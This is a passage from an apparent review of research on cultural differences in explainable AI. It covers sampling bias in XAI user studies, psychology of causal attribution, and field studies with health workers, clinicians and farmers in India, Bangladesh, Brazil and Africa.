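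Recruitment methods help explain the pattern. At CHI, 81% of the papers with a known country had recruited in a country where at least one author worked. Amazon Mechanical Turk, the most popular online platform in XAI, weakens that connection only slightly. Sixty of the 206 papers used it, and Peters and Carman cite research showing that about 80% of its workers are American. They recommend Prolific instead, which 19 papers used, and cite evidence that its participants are more diverse, more attentive and more honest. They also recommend LabintheWild, a site built to reach participants outside WEIRD countries.

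Switching platforms would probably increase the number of countries represented more than the variety of people. Anyone who signs up for online studies has an internet connection and can read well enough to follow written instructions, usually in English. Wardatzky and colleagues cite research in which Mechanical Turk workers were younger and better paid than the average person in their country. A researcher could recruit 200 people in Kenya this way and never reach a farmer who shares a basic phone with her family. Peters and Carman accept that conventional recruitment is still necessary for people without computers.

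All these reviews use country to stand for culture, often because the papers gave no other clue. The main weakness of this method is that it can misclassify people. If researchers recorded only where participants lived, an Indian engineer in California counts as WEIRD and a British manager in Nairobi as non-WEIRD. Peters and Carman suggest asking participants separately about nationality, ethnicity, country of residence, home language and a few relevant attitudes, then testing which of these best predicts their response to an explanation. Such a study might find that home language predicts responses and nationality doesn't, which counting countries can't show.

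Linxen and colleagues found 667 CHI papers that described participants' education in enough detail to compare. About 70% of the participants had been to university or were studying at one. Only 0.16% had stopped at primary school and 0.05% had no formal education, together roughly 300 people out of 149,000. All the recommender studies that gave a breakdown of education had also recruited mostly people who had a bachelor's degree or were studying for one. Income is harder to assess, since fewer than 5% of the CHI papers mentioned it, and most of those described their participants only as "low income".

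These figures suggest that people with little schooling are more under-represented than people in non-WEIRD countries. A study of university students in Delhi would add participants from a non-WEIRD country, but none with little schooling. Conversely, Linxen and colleagues point to CHI research with poorer and less educated Americans, which is counted as Western but may still be relevant to some users in the Global South.

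### Studies published since 2022

A search found no count of participants' countries in XAI user studies from 2023 to 2026. The review by Wardatzky and colleagues came out in December 2024 but only covers studies up to 2022. The figures therefore mostly describe research from before chatbots became a common source of explanations.

These counts may be out of date, because the neighbouring field of human-computer interaction was changing quickly. At CHI, the non-Western share of samples rose from 16% in 2016 to 30% in 2020, while the American share fell from 38% to 25%. Linxen and colleagues attribute this to several developments, including more online studies that covered several countries and the growth of research on technology in developing regions. The conference's move from North America to Glasgow in 2019 may also have contributed. The published counts don't show whether XAI has changed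 in the same way, but if it has, the WEIRD share in 2026 would be noticeably below 81%.

More recent reviews have tended to record other details about participants. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) covers 79 studies from 2019 to 2024 and separates the 29 with domain experts from the 33 with non-experts. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies found in searches up to January 2024. Its researchers recorded where each paper's authors worked and the participants' age, gender, education, race, income and occupation, but their list does not include the participants' country. Half of the 121 studies did not report age, and fewer than half reported gender.

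A recount could start from existing collections of studies. *User-Centered Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Al-Ansari, Al-Thani and Al-Mansoori, covers 101 studies from 2018 to 2023, and *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) reviews 65. Peters and Carman have published their data and coding rules, so another team could apply the same categories to these newer collections. The recount would still depend on researchers reporting where their participants live, information that was missing from 99 of the 206 papers.

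## Cultural differences in what counts as a good explanation

Most XAI studies recruited participants in Western countries, which matters if people in different cultures respond differently to AI explanations. Peters and Carman suspect that they do, and argue that the most common explanations may suit Western users best. They base this on research into how people explain each other's behaviour.

### The argument from psychology

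They distinguish internalist explanations, which cite an agent's inner states or parameters, from externalist ones, which cite its role, rules, context or social situation. For example, one person might say that a nurse helped a patient because she wanted to, while another might say that looking after patients is her job.

Most XAI methods for lay users cite factors inside the model, often in words that suggest the system has a mind, such as "thinks" or "knows". Some researchers defend this style on the grounds that people expect explanations in terms of beliefs and desires and find them short and easy to understand. Peters and Carman reply that this preference may not be universal. Psychologists found that participants in individualist cultures, where people often see the self as separate from others, mainly cited inner states in their explanations. Participants in collectivist cultures,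 where people often see the self as bound up with others, more often cited norms, roles and circumstances. Peters and Carman cite an estimate that 70% of the world's population lives in collectivist cultures.

They then checked which kind of explanation XAI researchers had tested. Of the 206 user studies they reviewed, 183 focused on internalist explanations. Only seven considered social rules, context or social functions, and none compared people's responses to the two kinds.

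To illustrate the difference, Peters and Carman rewrote four internalist outputs from published studies as externalist ones. In one original, Wiski, software that recommends exercises, "thinks your current level matches that of this exercise". In the externalist version, the reason is that the exercise had suited most other users at the same level. This pair would make a poor experiment, because the second version also adds evidence about other users, which people anywhere might welcome. A pair about a program called ShapeBot avoids this problem, because both versions cite the same factors. ShapeBot either "knows" the answer because it "realizes" that these factors are present, or has the task of giving that answer when they are present.

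Feature attributions fit the internalist label less well than this mental language does. Peters and Carman class feature importance as internalist because it is supposed to capture the model's decision parameters. In psychology, however, an internal cause is something about the person whose behaviour is being explained, such as a belief or a character trait. When a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's debt, the debt is external to the model, just as it would be external to a human loan officer who refused for the same reason. Under the psychologists' definition, some of the 183 studies might count as externalist.

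### What the psychologists measured

In 1984, in one of the earliest studies that Peters and Carman cite, Miller asked people in the United States and Hindus in India to explain another person's behaviour, then calculated what share of their reasons concerned the person rather than the situation. Macmillan's textbook figure *Cultural difference in making attributions*, based on Miller's data, shows that the Americans gave a larger share of personal reasons. The gap was wider for adults than for children, which suggests that people learn the difference as they grow up.

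Two people can cite the same number of character traits in their explanations, yet traits can make up a different share of their reasons. Suppose an American and an Indian each mention three traits, but the American adds one circumstance and the Indian adds three. Traits then make up 75% of the American's reasons and 50% of the Indian's.

In 2003, Choi and colleagues measured how much information people thought was relevant. Klein, Lin and colleagues repeated their task in *Cultural Differences in Cognition* (2009) with 379 undergraduates in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. Participants imagined being a police officer who had to work out why a graduate student had murdered a professor. They read 97 statements, including one about whether the professor liked to attend parties, and marked those they considered irrelevant to the motive.

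The Americans excluded 51 statements on average and the Koreans 39, with the Japanese and Taiwanese close to the Koreans. All three groups differed significantly from the Americans, which replicated the earlier finding and extended it to two more places. The groups still overlapped a great deal. Assuming roughly normal distributions with the reported averages and spread, a randomly chosen American would exclude more statements than a randomly chosen Korean about 71% of the time.

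The same students also rated how well 28 statements about explaining behaviour described them, and these ratings fit the theory much less well. Each scale below runs from 4 to 28.

| Measure | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements excluded, out of 97 | 42.3 | 39.0 | 40.2 | 51.1 |
| Preference for complex explanations | 18.4 | 19.8 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| Attention to complex inner causes | 22.4 | 22.4 | 20.9 | 20.5 |
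| Attention to complex outside causes | 19.7 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 21.1 |

The Japanese and Korean students reported significantly more interest in complex internal causes than the Americans did, the opposite of what a simple division between internalist and externalist cultures would predict. The groups did not differ significantly on external causes. The Taiwanese students had a significantly weaker preference for complex explanations than the Americans, but the Koreans did not. Self-ratings are weaker evidence than the murder task because people may compare themselves with those around them, but these differences are still a reason not to treat East Asia as a single audience.

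Other tasks in the study gave mixed results. For example, theory predicted that Americans would copy a line's exact length more accurately and its length relative to a frame less accurately, but they were less accurate at both. Klein and colleagues suspect that differences between the student groups distorted some comparisons. Men made up 61% of the Japanese group and 21% of the American one.

A third line of research concerns how much detail people want. *Influencing Preferences for Different Types of Causal Explanation of Complex Events* (2014) describes three experiments in which college students judged explanations of the American economic collapse of 2007–2008 and of the US military's sudden success in Iraq in 2007. Some explanations gave one cause, some listed several, and some described how several causes worked together. Malaysian students of Chinese ethnicity preferred complex explanations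 more than American students did.

That difference disappeared when students could not compare the explanations, and preference for simple explanations grew. This matters for XAI because a loan applicant normally receives only one explanation. It may also help explain why participants in the survey by Ahn and colleagues, who compared explanations side by side, preferred the complete one. Both events in the 2014 experiments were American, so familiarity with them could account for part of the national difference.

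### Adding context

Designers should replace internalist explanations for people in collectivist cultures if those people care less about inner causes. If they care just as much about inner causes but more about the situation, designers should keep those explanations and add context.

Norenzayan, Choi and Nisbett separated these two possibilities in *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Inference*. They gave 100 Korean and 97 European American students short descriptions of two people, one of whom had behaved in a more helpful, talkative or dishonest way than the other. Students estimated the chance, from 50% (no way to tell) to 100%, that the same person would do so again. Overall, the Koreans relied on personality as much as the Americans did.

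The students then read three arguments about what drives behaviour and rated their agreement from 1 to 9.

| Argument | Korean students | American students |
|---|---|---|
| Personality is powerful and stable | 5.19 | 5.00 |
| The situation matters more than personality | 5.91 | 5.43 |
| Personality and situation interact | 7.79 | 7.95 |

The two groups differed significantly only on the second argument, and the difference was small, at about 0.3 standard deviations. Both groups agreed most with the third argument. Students' agreement with the first argument was unrelated to their agreement with the second, so those who believed more strongly in the power of situations were no more likely to doubt the power of personality. A 1999 review by Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan had similarly concluded, from a wider body of research, that people across cultures commonly explain behaviour through character,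 and that East Asians differ mainly in giving more weight to context.

These results weaken the case for two opposite styles of AI explanation. A loan refusal based on them would still tell both Korean and American applicants that debt counted against them. It might add the bank's threshold, the policy behind it and what happened to similar applicants, though the research did not test whether Korean applicants would value these additions more than American ones.

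Norenzayan and colleagues also expected culture to affect how people explain events more than how they predict them. Someone who learns that a man lashed out after an insult can easily attribute it to the insult, but predicting whether he will lash out is harder because not everybody reacts that way. Consistent with this, Koreans gave more weight to the situation in their predictions only when the description made it prominent. XAI studies often test understanding by asking people to predict a system's output, which might reveal less cultural variation than asking whether an explanation satisfied them.

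Culture may also affect how much a cause influences people's judgments once they have identified it. In *Not That Important Why You Did It*, Park reports studies in which participants judged how well offenders could return to society after punishment and rehabilitation. The perceived causes of the crimes influenced European Americans' predictions more than those of Asians and Asian Americans. Two loan officers could therefore agree on why a model rejected an applicant but give that reason different weight in their own decisions.

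Nearly all of this research compares students in East Asia with students in the United States. Klein and colleagues recommend studying the Indian subcontinent, the Arab Middle East, South America and sub-Saharan Africa, where they think researchers may find other kinds of differences. Bender and Beller think the role of culture in causal thinking is poorly understood. Miller's study included India, but the research as a whole provides little evidence about how people in most of the Global South explain behaviour, and less about those who never went to university.

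### From people to machines

The largest gap in the argument is that these experiments concern human behaviour rather than AI outputs. Peters and Carman acknowledge this. In 2024 they knew of no study that had compared how people in different cultures respond to internalist and externalist AI outputs, and they described a cultural difference as likely but not established.

In *Culture and Cause*, Morris and Peng found that American and Chinese students differed in how they perceived the causes of social events but not of physical ones. They also found that English-language newspapers attributed crimes more to the offender's character, while Chinese-language newspapers attributed the same crimes more to circumstances. If people see a credit model as a machine that processes numbers, they may explain its outputs as they would a physical event, and the cultural difference may not apply.

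People in some countries find AI more humanlike than people in others do. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025) compared ratings from people in ten countries who had talked with a chatbot. The 600 participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated its humanlikeness 3.98 on average, compared with 3.29 for the 500 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Findings about social explanation might therefore apply to chatbots more readily in the first six countries, which are all in the Global South.

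The grouping does not match the divide between individualist and collectivist cultures, because Japan and South Korea fall on the same side as the United States. Wealth or experience with technology could explain the grouping as well as culture could, although the study found no significant difference between people who had used AI more and less. Peters and Carman also list an earlier study with the opposite pattern, in which non-WEIRD participants stressed that virtual agents were artificial and WEIRD participants stressed their human qualities. A conversational chatbot also invites comparison with a person far more than a credit score does.

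### Comparisons between countries

In *The Influence of Content and Explainability*, Said, Kang and Potinteu tested explanations of AI in Germany and South Korea. They built ExplainitAI, a chatbot based on GPT-4, and recruited 297 people across the two countries, using quotas to control the make-up of each sample. They varied the topic of the chatbot's answers and the contextual information that came with them, which is one aspect of explainability.

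Korean participants trusted the chatbot more, had better experiences with it and were more inclined to see AI as an opportunity. Both countries are rich and have widespread schooling, so poverty or illiteracy is unlikely to explain these differences. Participants trusted the chatbot less on disputed social topics such as migration than on health or entertainment.

Higher trust among Koreans does not mean that they need different explanations. Suppose, to take invented figures, that extra context raised average trust from 3.0 to 3.4 in Germany and from 3.6 to 4.0 in South Korea. The extra context would have had the same effect in both countries, so a designer could use one version of the explanation for both.

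*CompanionSim* (2026) found roughly this pattern with a different feature, an AI system behaving like a companion. Baseline ratings differed substantially across the four countries it compared, but people's reactions to the behaviour did not differ significantly between countries.

In the ExplainitAI experiment, by contrast, Said and colleagues report that country, topic and explainability interacted. This is better evidence for cultural tailoring than the difference in trust, since it suggests that the effect of an explanation depended partly on where people lived. But the effect also depended on the topic, which is evidence against a general rule such as giving Koreans more context. The sample was small for detecting such an interaction. If each person had seen only one of three kinds of topic and one of two levels of context, there would have been about 25 people in each combination. Contextual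 information also differs from an externalist explanation, because an answer can include more background without mentioning roles, rules or social circumstances.

A larger project is under way at the Worldwide Universities Network (WUN), a partnership of research universities. WUN's *Calibrating Trust Through Explainable AI* (2026) describes a planned online experiment in Asia, Europe, Oceania and North America, run by universities in Indonesia, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Canada. One group will use a version of ChatGPT that shows, in simple visuals or short messages, how confident it is and why it gave an answer. The other will use the standard version. Both groups will ask ChatGPT for help with medical test results, choosing a course or career, and managing emotions. They will answer questions about trust and understanding before and after. The description dates from March 2026 and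 includes no results.

Every region will follow the same procedure, so the project could show whether one set of explanations has different effects in different places. Indonesia is the only Global South country among the four, and the researchers will recruit mainly through Prolific, which cannot reach people who are offline. To measure calibrated trust, which means trusting right answers and doubting wrong ones, they would need to include some wrong answers and measure trust in each kind separately.

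### Measuring culture without stereotyping people

Dividing the world into individualist and collectivist countries can lead to bad explanations. The overlap in the murder task suggests that a system that assumed every Korean wanted extra context would misjudge many people. The labels are also less reliable than they look, because pooled survey results show European Americans to be no less collectivist than Japanese or Koreans, and the same person may hold more individualist values at school than at home.

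Peters and Carman themselves raise the risk of stereotyping. They use the two categories to find differences, not to define a culture. They suggest that researchers could drop the categories and ask when users from various backgrounds are satisfied with one kind of explanation, when they want the other, and whether this depends on the application.

They propose measuring the components of culture separately, including nationality, language and attitudes, to see which best predicts how people respond to an explanation. To measure attitudes, they would adapt items from a questionnaire by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, which covers values such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. The original questionnaire has 126 questions, too many for most XAI studies, and critics accuse Hofstede's theory of overgeneralising about nations.

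Peters and Carman cite research in which other groupings, such as ethnicity, explained almost nothing beyond what nationality explained. That would justify using country as a first variable in a large survey, but not choosing an individual's explanation by nationality. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that language models write differently about people when a prompt includes labels such as sex or race, and a nationality label could have similar effects.

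Finding the best predictor would also require choosing participants so that the possible predictors can be separated. In a study of Germans in Germany and Koreans in South Korea, nationality, residence and home language nearly always coincide, so no statistical method could show which one mattered. Including Koreans who live in Germany would separate nationality from residence. Within India, researchers could compare people who share a nationality but differ in home language, schooling and income. Researchers would also have to vary the explanation itself, because otherwise the strongest predictor might only identify people who rate AI more highly in general.

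## Field studies with users in the Global South

Most of the cross-cultural comparisons recruited students or people who answer surveys online. A few researchers have taken AI systems to health workers, farmers and patients in lower-income countries and asked them what they thought of the systems. Much of this work concerns community health workers (CHWs) in rural India, where about a million women work as Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs).

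### A video about a pneumonia app

Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *It cannot do all of my work*, interviewed 21 health workers in Uttar Pradesh by phone during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each worker first watched a short Hindi video in which a health worker points a phone camera at a sick baby and an app diagnoses pneumonia. The script mentioned that the app sometimes makes mistakes.

None of the participants could say what artificial intelligence was, but 17 said they would trust the app. One reasoned that it must be trustworthy because it was a machine. Six would accept its diagnosis over their own. Participants generally expected to notice a wrong diagnosis, and they usually planned to repeat the scan until the app gave the answer they believed. Repeating a measurement can correct for a badly placed thermometer, but an AI model may make the same mistake every time.

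The app in the video gave no reasons for its diagnosis, so the interviews could not show how health workers would interpret an explanation. Three of the four researchers investigated that question in their next study.

### A jaundice app with preset answers

*If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) is based on in-person meetings with 35 health workers, again in rural Uttar Pradesh. All were women, aged 30 to 54, with an average of 14 years in the job. Seven had university degrees, and the other 28 had finished middle school or high school. Most used smartphones, but none used a computer.

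The researchers built a mock app for diagnosing jaundice in newborns, a condition that turns the skin yellow. The yellowness usually starts at the head and spreads towards the hands and feet as the condition worsens, so health workers can judge severity by how far it has spread. Each participant photographed a life-size baby doll that the researchers had coloured yellow. The app contained no AI model, and it displayed a diagnosis of moderate or severe jaundice that the researchers had chosen before the interview.

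The app then showed two explanations, which imitated LIME and SHAP and marked the parts of the photograph that had supposedly influenced the result. These were the hands and feet for severe jaundice, and the shoulders, arms, torso and legs for moderate jaundice. The LIME screen showed the original photograph beside one marked copy, while the SHAP screen showed it with three, labelled "mild", "moderate" and "severe". Each of the three was meant to show the evidence for and against that result, and the app ordered them by its supposed confidence.

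Before the interviews, staff from a local partner organisation reviewed the screens. They objected to the red that both methods normally use, because public health materials often use red to mean danger. In LIME, red marks areas that count against the prediction, so a health worker might have mistaken the healthy parts of the baby for the diseased ones. The researchers changed the colours and translated the text into Hindi.

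| Meaning of the colour | LIME, usual | LIME, in the study | SHAP, usual | SHAP, in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the prediction | Green | Yellow | Red | Yellow |
| Counts against the prediction | Red | Grey | Blue | Green |

Yellow solved the problem with red but had a drawback of its own, since it is also the colour of jaundice.

### How the health workers read the explanations

All 35 participants struggled with the explanations. Most thought the marked areas showed where the baby had jaundice, but they were meant to show what had influenced the app. These two readings often coincide, because a yellow hand is both a symptom and evidence, but they differ when the evidence is the absence of a symptom. When asked why the baby's foot was not yellow, one participant answered that there was less jaundice in the foot. The explanation was meant to show that the foot's normal colour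 had led the app to classify the jaundice as "moderate" rather than "severe".

This misreading also interfered with what participants already knew. When they discussed jaundice on its own, all of them understood that it affects the whole body. But while looking at the explanations, they began to describe some body parts as having more jaundice than others.

Several participants read the SHAP pictures as a story. One thought the baby had been sick, had improved with medicine and had then relapsed. Others thought they showed several babies with different degrees of illness. The researchers added a Hindi caption identifying the first picture as the one the participant had taken, but most participants still did not understand that this picture was only for reference.

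The numbers and scales caused similar trouble:

- Only one of the 35 could make effective use of the bar that explained the colours. Another saw that it was three-quarters yellow and concluded that three out of four parts of the child had jaundice.
- One participant took a confidence of 95% for a body temperature, since 95°F is only slightly below normal. The other pictures had confidences of 3% and 2%, which made no sense as temperatures.
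- The researchers then tried showing confidence through the size of the pictures, and several participants thought they were looking at children of different ages.
- Many read −0.000010 as 10.

Participants also treated the result as certain. They compared the app to thermometers and blood pressure monitors, which give a reading without explaining it, and one said that "a machine can never be wrong". When an explanation conflicted with what they knew about jaundice, they doubted their own knowledge.

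One participant was more cautious because of a translation problem. The closest Hindi word to "predicted" also means "prophecy", and she took it to mean that the result was uncertain and a doctor would make the actual diagnosis. Okolo and colleagues give this as an example of a language barrier, but her reading was safer than the belief that the app could not be wrong.

### Why they still wanted explanations

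Despite their confusion, the health workers strongly supported including explanations in the app. They had received only a few weeks of medical training, and many hoped that an app with explanations would teach them to recognise jaundice. They also wanted to show the explanations to parents. Two participants said that patients already trusted them more when they used printed pictures, and others expected an explanation to prove that the diagnosis was not arbitrary. One warned that too much detail would make villagers panic.

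These answers are about explanations participants hoped for, since they could not follow the ones they saw. The woman whose words became the paper's title called both versions "very confusing" and wanted them removed unless the researchers could make them understandable. Some participants may also have answered out of politeness. The interviews took place at health centres with a staff member from the partner organisation present, and the researchers acknowledge that their own education and status gave them power over the participants. But people who were only being polite would probably have criticised the screens less.

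The wish to show explanations to parents carries a risk. Most participants already trusted the app, and the explanations strengthened that trust. A health worker who misread a picture and showed it to a family would pass on her mistake with the app's authority behind it. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when 20 ASHAs in Rajasthan tried a chatbot for practising conversations about family planning. Several proposed playing its audio to a woman's relatives, which would mean using a training tool for persuasion.

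### Colour and the design recommendations

The researchers kept revising the jaundice app between interviews. They first replaced yellow and grey in the LIME picture with dark and light pink, which participants did not associate with danger. Participants then assumed that dark pink meant more severe jaundice.

The next version had no colours. In the SHAP pictures, circles marked the more important areas and squares the less important ones. The LIME screen had a single picture, with outlines and written labels. Some participants came closer to the intended meaning. One explained that the stomach, feet, chest and shoulders had informed the computer more. Another thought the stomach mattered most because it had the biggest circle, but that circle was bigger only because the stomach is a bigger area.

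According to the paper's results, only a few participants benefited from this, and most still took the circled areas for symptoms. Its discussion describes a drastic improvement, which the results don't support. Even the smaller benefit may not come from removing colour, because the researchers changed the labels and layout at the same time and some participants needed help from the interviewer.

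Based on the interviews, Okolo and colleagues recommend that explanations for health workers leave out decimals and minus signs and not depend on long text, which participants tended to skip. They also recommend a short tutorial on the app and its explanations, and suggest that researchers write a glossary of AI terms in local languages and explore audio. They say designers should find out what health workers do when a rapid diagnostic test is inconclusive, such as repeating it or referring the patient, and build a similar procedure into the app for uncertain predictions.

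Participants wanted the app to name the symptoms behind its result. For example, it might say that the baby's palms and soles looked yellow, which is a sign of severe jaundice. This fits the way they already read the pictures and would give them something to tell parents. With a real AI model, the designer would have to check that the symptom had influenced the result. A model might respond to the lighting or the colour of a blanket, and a sentence about yellow palms would then hide the fault. Of these recommendations, the study tested only the changes to colour, labels and layout.

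### Four possible causes of the confusion

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show why the explanations failed. The participants had less schooling than most people in XAI studies, little experience with computers and none with AI. They lived in a different culture from the people who developed LIME and SHAP. The screens were also confusing. Any of these could have caused the misreadings, and they probably acted together.

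The seven women with degrees struggled too, which suggests limited schooling was not the only cause. Professional data scientists also misread SHAP charts, so part of the difficulty may lie in the method. The design invited some of the errors, because someone who sees yellow patches on a baby with jaundice, under the word "severe", could reasonably think the patches show severe jaundice. Okolo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the problem was their pictures, the complexity of diagnosing jaundice, or LIME and SHAP.

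To separate these causes, researchers could show the same screens to Hindi-speaking hospital nurses, who have more schooling, and to health workers who have used diagnostic apps for years. They could also randomly assign each participant to one design. Testing a similar group of health workers in another country would help show whether culture matters.

The app also gave no results that were known to be right or wrong, and participants did not have to decide what to do for a patient, so the evidence of overreliance comes from what they said. The study gives much stronger evidence for the narrower claim that translating and recolouring the standard explanations was not enough to make them usable by these women.

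### The same advice in four voices

In a later study, *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) did ask health workers whether they would follow wrong advice. They interviewed 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan in August 2024. Chatbots for ASHAs already exist, such as the WhatsApp service described in *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2025), but the participants had never used one. They looked at still images of chatbot conversations.

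The researchers wrote each piece of advice in four versions. For a question about when to give a tuberculosis vaccine, the neutral version gave only the answer, which was at birth, or within the first year if missed. The second added that 84% of ASHAs in the area did this. The third attributed the advice to Radhika, a fellow ASHA, and the fourth to Health Department guidelines. The last three versions give the reader a reason to believe the answer, but none of the four explains how an AI system reached it.

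Participants first chose between pairs of chatbots. They then read four answers, some correct and some wrong, and said whether they would follow each one. Half the questions had clear answers in the official training. For the other half, the training was harder to apply, as when a woman wants to give birth in a clinic and her family objects. In that example, the correct advice was to keep counselling the family and the wrong advice was to stop. The table's counts of how often participants followed the advice are calculated from the paper's percentages.

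| Source of the advice | Comparisons won, out of 61 | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed, clear questions | Wrong advice followed, ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fellow ASHA's story | 53 | 24 of 28 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| What most ASHAs do | 36 | 23 of 29 | 8 of 14 (57%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| None (neutral) | 22 | 21 of 25 | 10 of 18 (56%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
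| Health Department | 11 | 35 of 39 | 1 of 11 (9%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

The most popular version also led participants to accept almost all of the wrong advice. They said it felt like talking to a colleague whom they could ask about menstruation or contraception without being judged. One recalled a supervisor scolding her in front of 15 other ASHAs over a typing mistake, after which she stopped asking about her mistakes. The Health Department version reminded participants of official circulars. They liked it least, but they rejected nearly all of its wrong advice and accepted most of its correct advice.

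Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that ambiguity strengthened the effect of the stories. The evidence for this is weak because the rise from 90% to 100% is a difference of two answers, and the paper prints the same regression results for both kinds of question. Participants relied too much on the fellow ASHA's story even when the correct answer was clear.

The researchers attribute the Health Department result to its formal tone, which made participants slow down and compare the advice with what they knew. Another possible reason is that ASHAs learn the official guidelines in training, so they can recognise a false statement about them. They have less to check in a story about a colleague who stopped counselling a family, which could be true even if she was wrong to stop.

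Some researchers expect that explaining AI outputs through social context will suit collectivist cultures. Two of the four chatbot versions took this approach by citing what other ASHAs do. Participants preferred both to the neutral version, but neither made them better at rejecting wrong advice. Choosing a chatbot by which one ASHAs liked best would have selected the least safe version. The study measured stated intentions in a single group of workers, so it cannot show what ASHAs would do on a home visit or whether people elsewhere would respond differently.

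### Explaining health workers' records to their supervisors

*Measuring Data Collection Diligence for Community Healthcare*, by Karunasena, Ambiya and colleagues, describes an earlier project in Rajasthan that involved explanations about health workers. The team worked with the non-profit Khushi Baby to detect unreliable medical records. Government midwives hold weekly health camps in villages and record the results. Some records look invented, for example when a large share of a midwife's blood pressure readings are exactly 120/80 or 110/70. The team's system checks each midwife's records against 11 rules of this kind and scores her relative to her colleagues.

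The first version explained a midwife's past record by giving each rule an importance weight, much as a feature attribution does. Khushi Baby's field team found these descriptions useless. The researchers replaced them with descriptions of three typical patterns of record-keeping, at several levels of detail. The top level gives only a judgement of diligent or not diligent. The next shows which of the most informative rules were the problem, and another covers more rules.

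The system also allows changes to its rules, which proved useful when the team learned that a common haemoglobin test gives readings only in steps of two. Updating the rules keeps the system accurate as conditions change, but this was a separate feature and did not replace the failed explanations.

The paper reports the field team's rejection of the weights as a lesson from development and does not test the two kinds of explanation against each other. Its field test, in February and March 2021, examined the scores, and observers who spent a week with a midwife agreed with the system in 24 of 36 cases. The paper does not show whether the new descriptions led supervisors to better decisions.

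The midwives might need a different explanation than their supervisors do. A midwife who lacks a working blood pressure monitor would want to know which records had lowered her score and how to report the missing equipment. The researchers planned to send midwives encouraging messages, but in the paper they keep most of the rules secret and do not test any explanation on the midwives themselves.

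The Indian studies also relied on few organisations. Both studies by Okolo and her co-authors recruited through the same organisation in Uttar Pradesh, and Khushi Baby was a partner in both the chatbot-framing study and this one. Health workers trained by such organisations may be more used to digital tools, and more welcoming to researchers, than other health workers.

### Clinicians in Bangladesh and technicians in Brazil

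People with more medical training may want more from an explanation. In *Bridging the Trust Gap*, Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026) surveyed 14 clinicians in Bangladesh online about a model that predicts risk in pregnancy. For each of three invented or representative cases, the clinicians chose among a risk score alone, a SHAP explanation, and a combination of SHAP scores, clinical measurements and rules based on obstetric guidelines.

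Clinicians chose the combination 30 times out of 42, SHAP alone 10 times and the bare score twice. The split was much closer for the high-risk patient, for whom eight chose the combination and six chose SHAP alone. The combination contained the most information, so clinicians may have chosen it because they wanted more detail of any kind. Ratings for clarity averaged about 3 out of 5.

In 23 of the 42 responses to Yesmin and colleagues' survey, the clinician said they would trust the explanations in practice. The paper concludes that the combination improves trust, but it reports trust by patient and not by type of explanation, so it cannot support that conclusion. The survey also did not measure whether the clinicians made better decisions.

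The most influential factor in the model was access to healthcare, but the researchers had added synthetic scores for it to an existing dataset. Even an explanation that was clear, popular and faithful to the model could give a clinician a main reason based on something nobody had measured in the patient. The clinicians did notice other gaps, including how many weeks pregnant the patient was and whether she had had complications in earlier pregnancies.

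Ten of the 14 respondents worked in teaching hospitals and only two in rural facilities, and all had less than five years' experience. Half named internet connectivity as a barrier to using the system, and three mentioned language. The findings therefore apply more to junior doctors in large hospitals than to village clinic staff.

In Brazil, the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI studied technicians who record electrocardiograms, tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Portal Telemedicina, their employer's partner, connects more than 500 clinics to major hospitals. Doctors often discover that a tracing is unreadable only after the patient has gone home, which is a serious problem for someone who has travelled from a remote area. The company designed an AI system to warn the technician about an unreadable tracing while the patient is still there.

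Partnership on AI's *Studying AI Explanations to Improve Healthcare for Underserved Communities* describes interviews with executives, engineers and technicians about what the warning should explain. The researchers chose a saliency map, which colours the parts of the tracing that most influenced the AI, hoping it would help technicians fix the problem. The map can show where a tracing is poor, but the technician still has to work out whether an electrode is loose or the patient moved. The researchers designed a long-term study of whether the maps lead to better tracings, but the article reports no results from it.

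### Farmers, currency dealers and human explainers

*A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI* (Effoduh, 2024) draws on interviews with 255 people, mostly in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the article, which presents short accounts of people using AI at work. It does not test any explanations, but it covers kinds of users who seldom appear in experiments.

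Some cattle herders in Kenya used software that assessed their animals from photographs. It regularly labelled healthy Boran and Sahiwal cows as undernourished because these breeds are naturally lean. The software displayed a template of ideal weight that resembled larger Western breeds. The herders suspected that the template caused the errors, but they could not confirm this or tell the developers about their breeds. Some then found it hard to justify the suggested treatments, even when the treatments might have been right.

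The herders knew their animals well enough to doubt the software, whereas the health workers had questioned their own judgment. The template may have helped the herders by showing them what the software was treating as normal. A sentence naming the breeds in the training data might be a useful explanation for them, since it is simpler than a map of influential pixels and more relevant to their problem.

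Currency dealers in Nigeria used an app to forecast black-market exchange rates, and their customers asked where the forecasts came from. Some dealers wondered who had built the app, so that they could rely on the developers' reputation. Knowing the developers would not explain a forecast or guarantee that it was right, but it would give dealers someone to hold responsible. Effoduh also found no credit-scoring tool in the region that could explain how membership of a *chama*, an informal savings and lending group common in Kenya, affected a person's score.

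The most developed example comes from Tanzania, where a women's health organisation used AI to interpret ultrasound scans. Some women became worried when the software flagged a possible problem without giving a reason, or when its assessment changed between visits. The organisation's staff, mainly midwives and public health specialists, asked the developers for training. The staff then explained the results to the women in person and in Swahili, described possible errors and advised on when to seek further tests.

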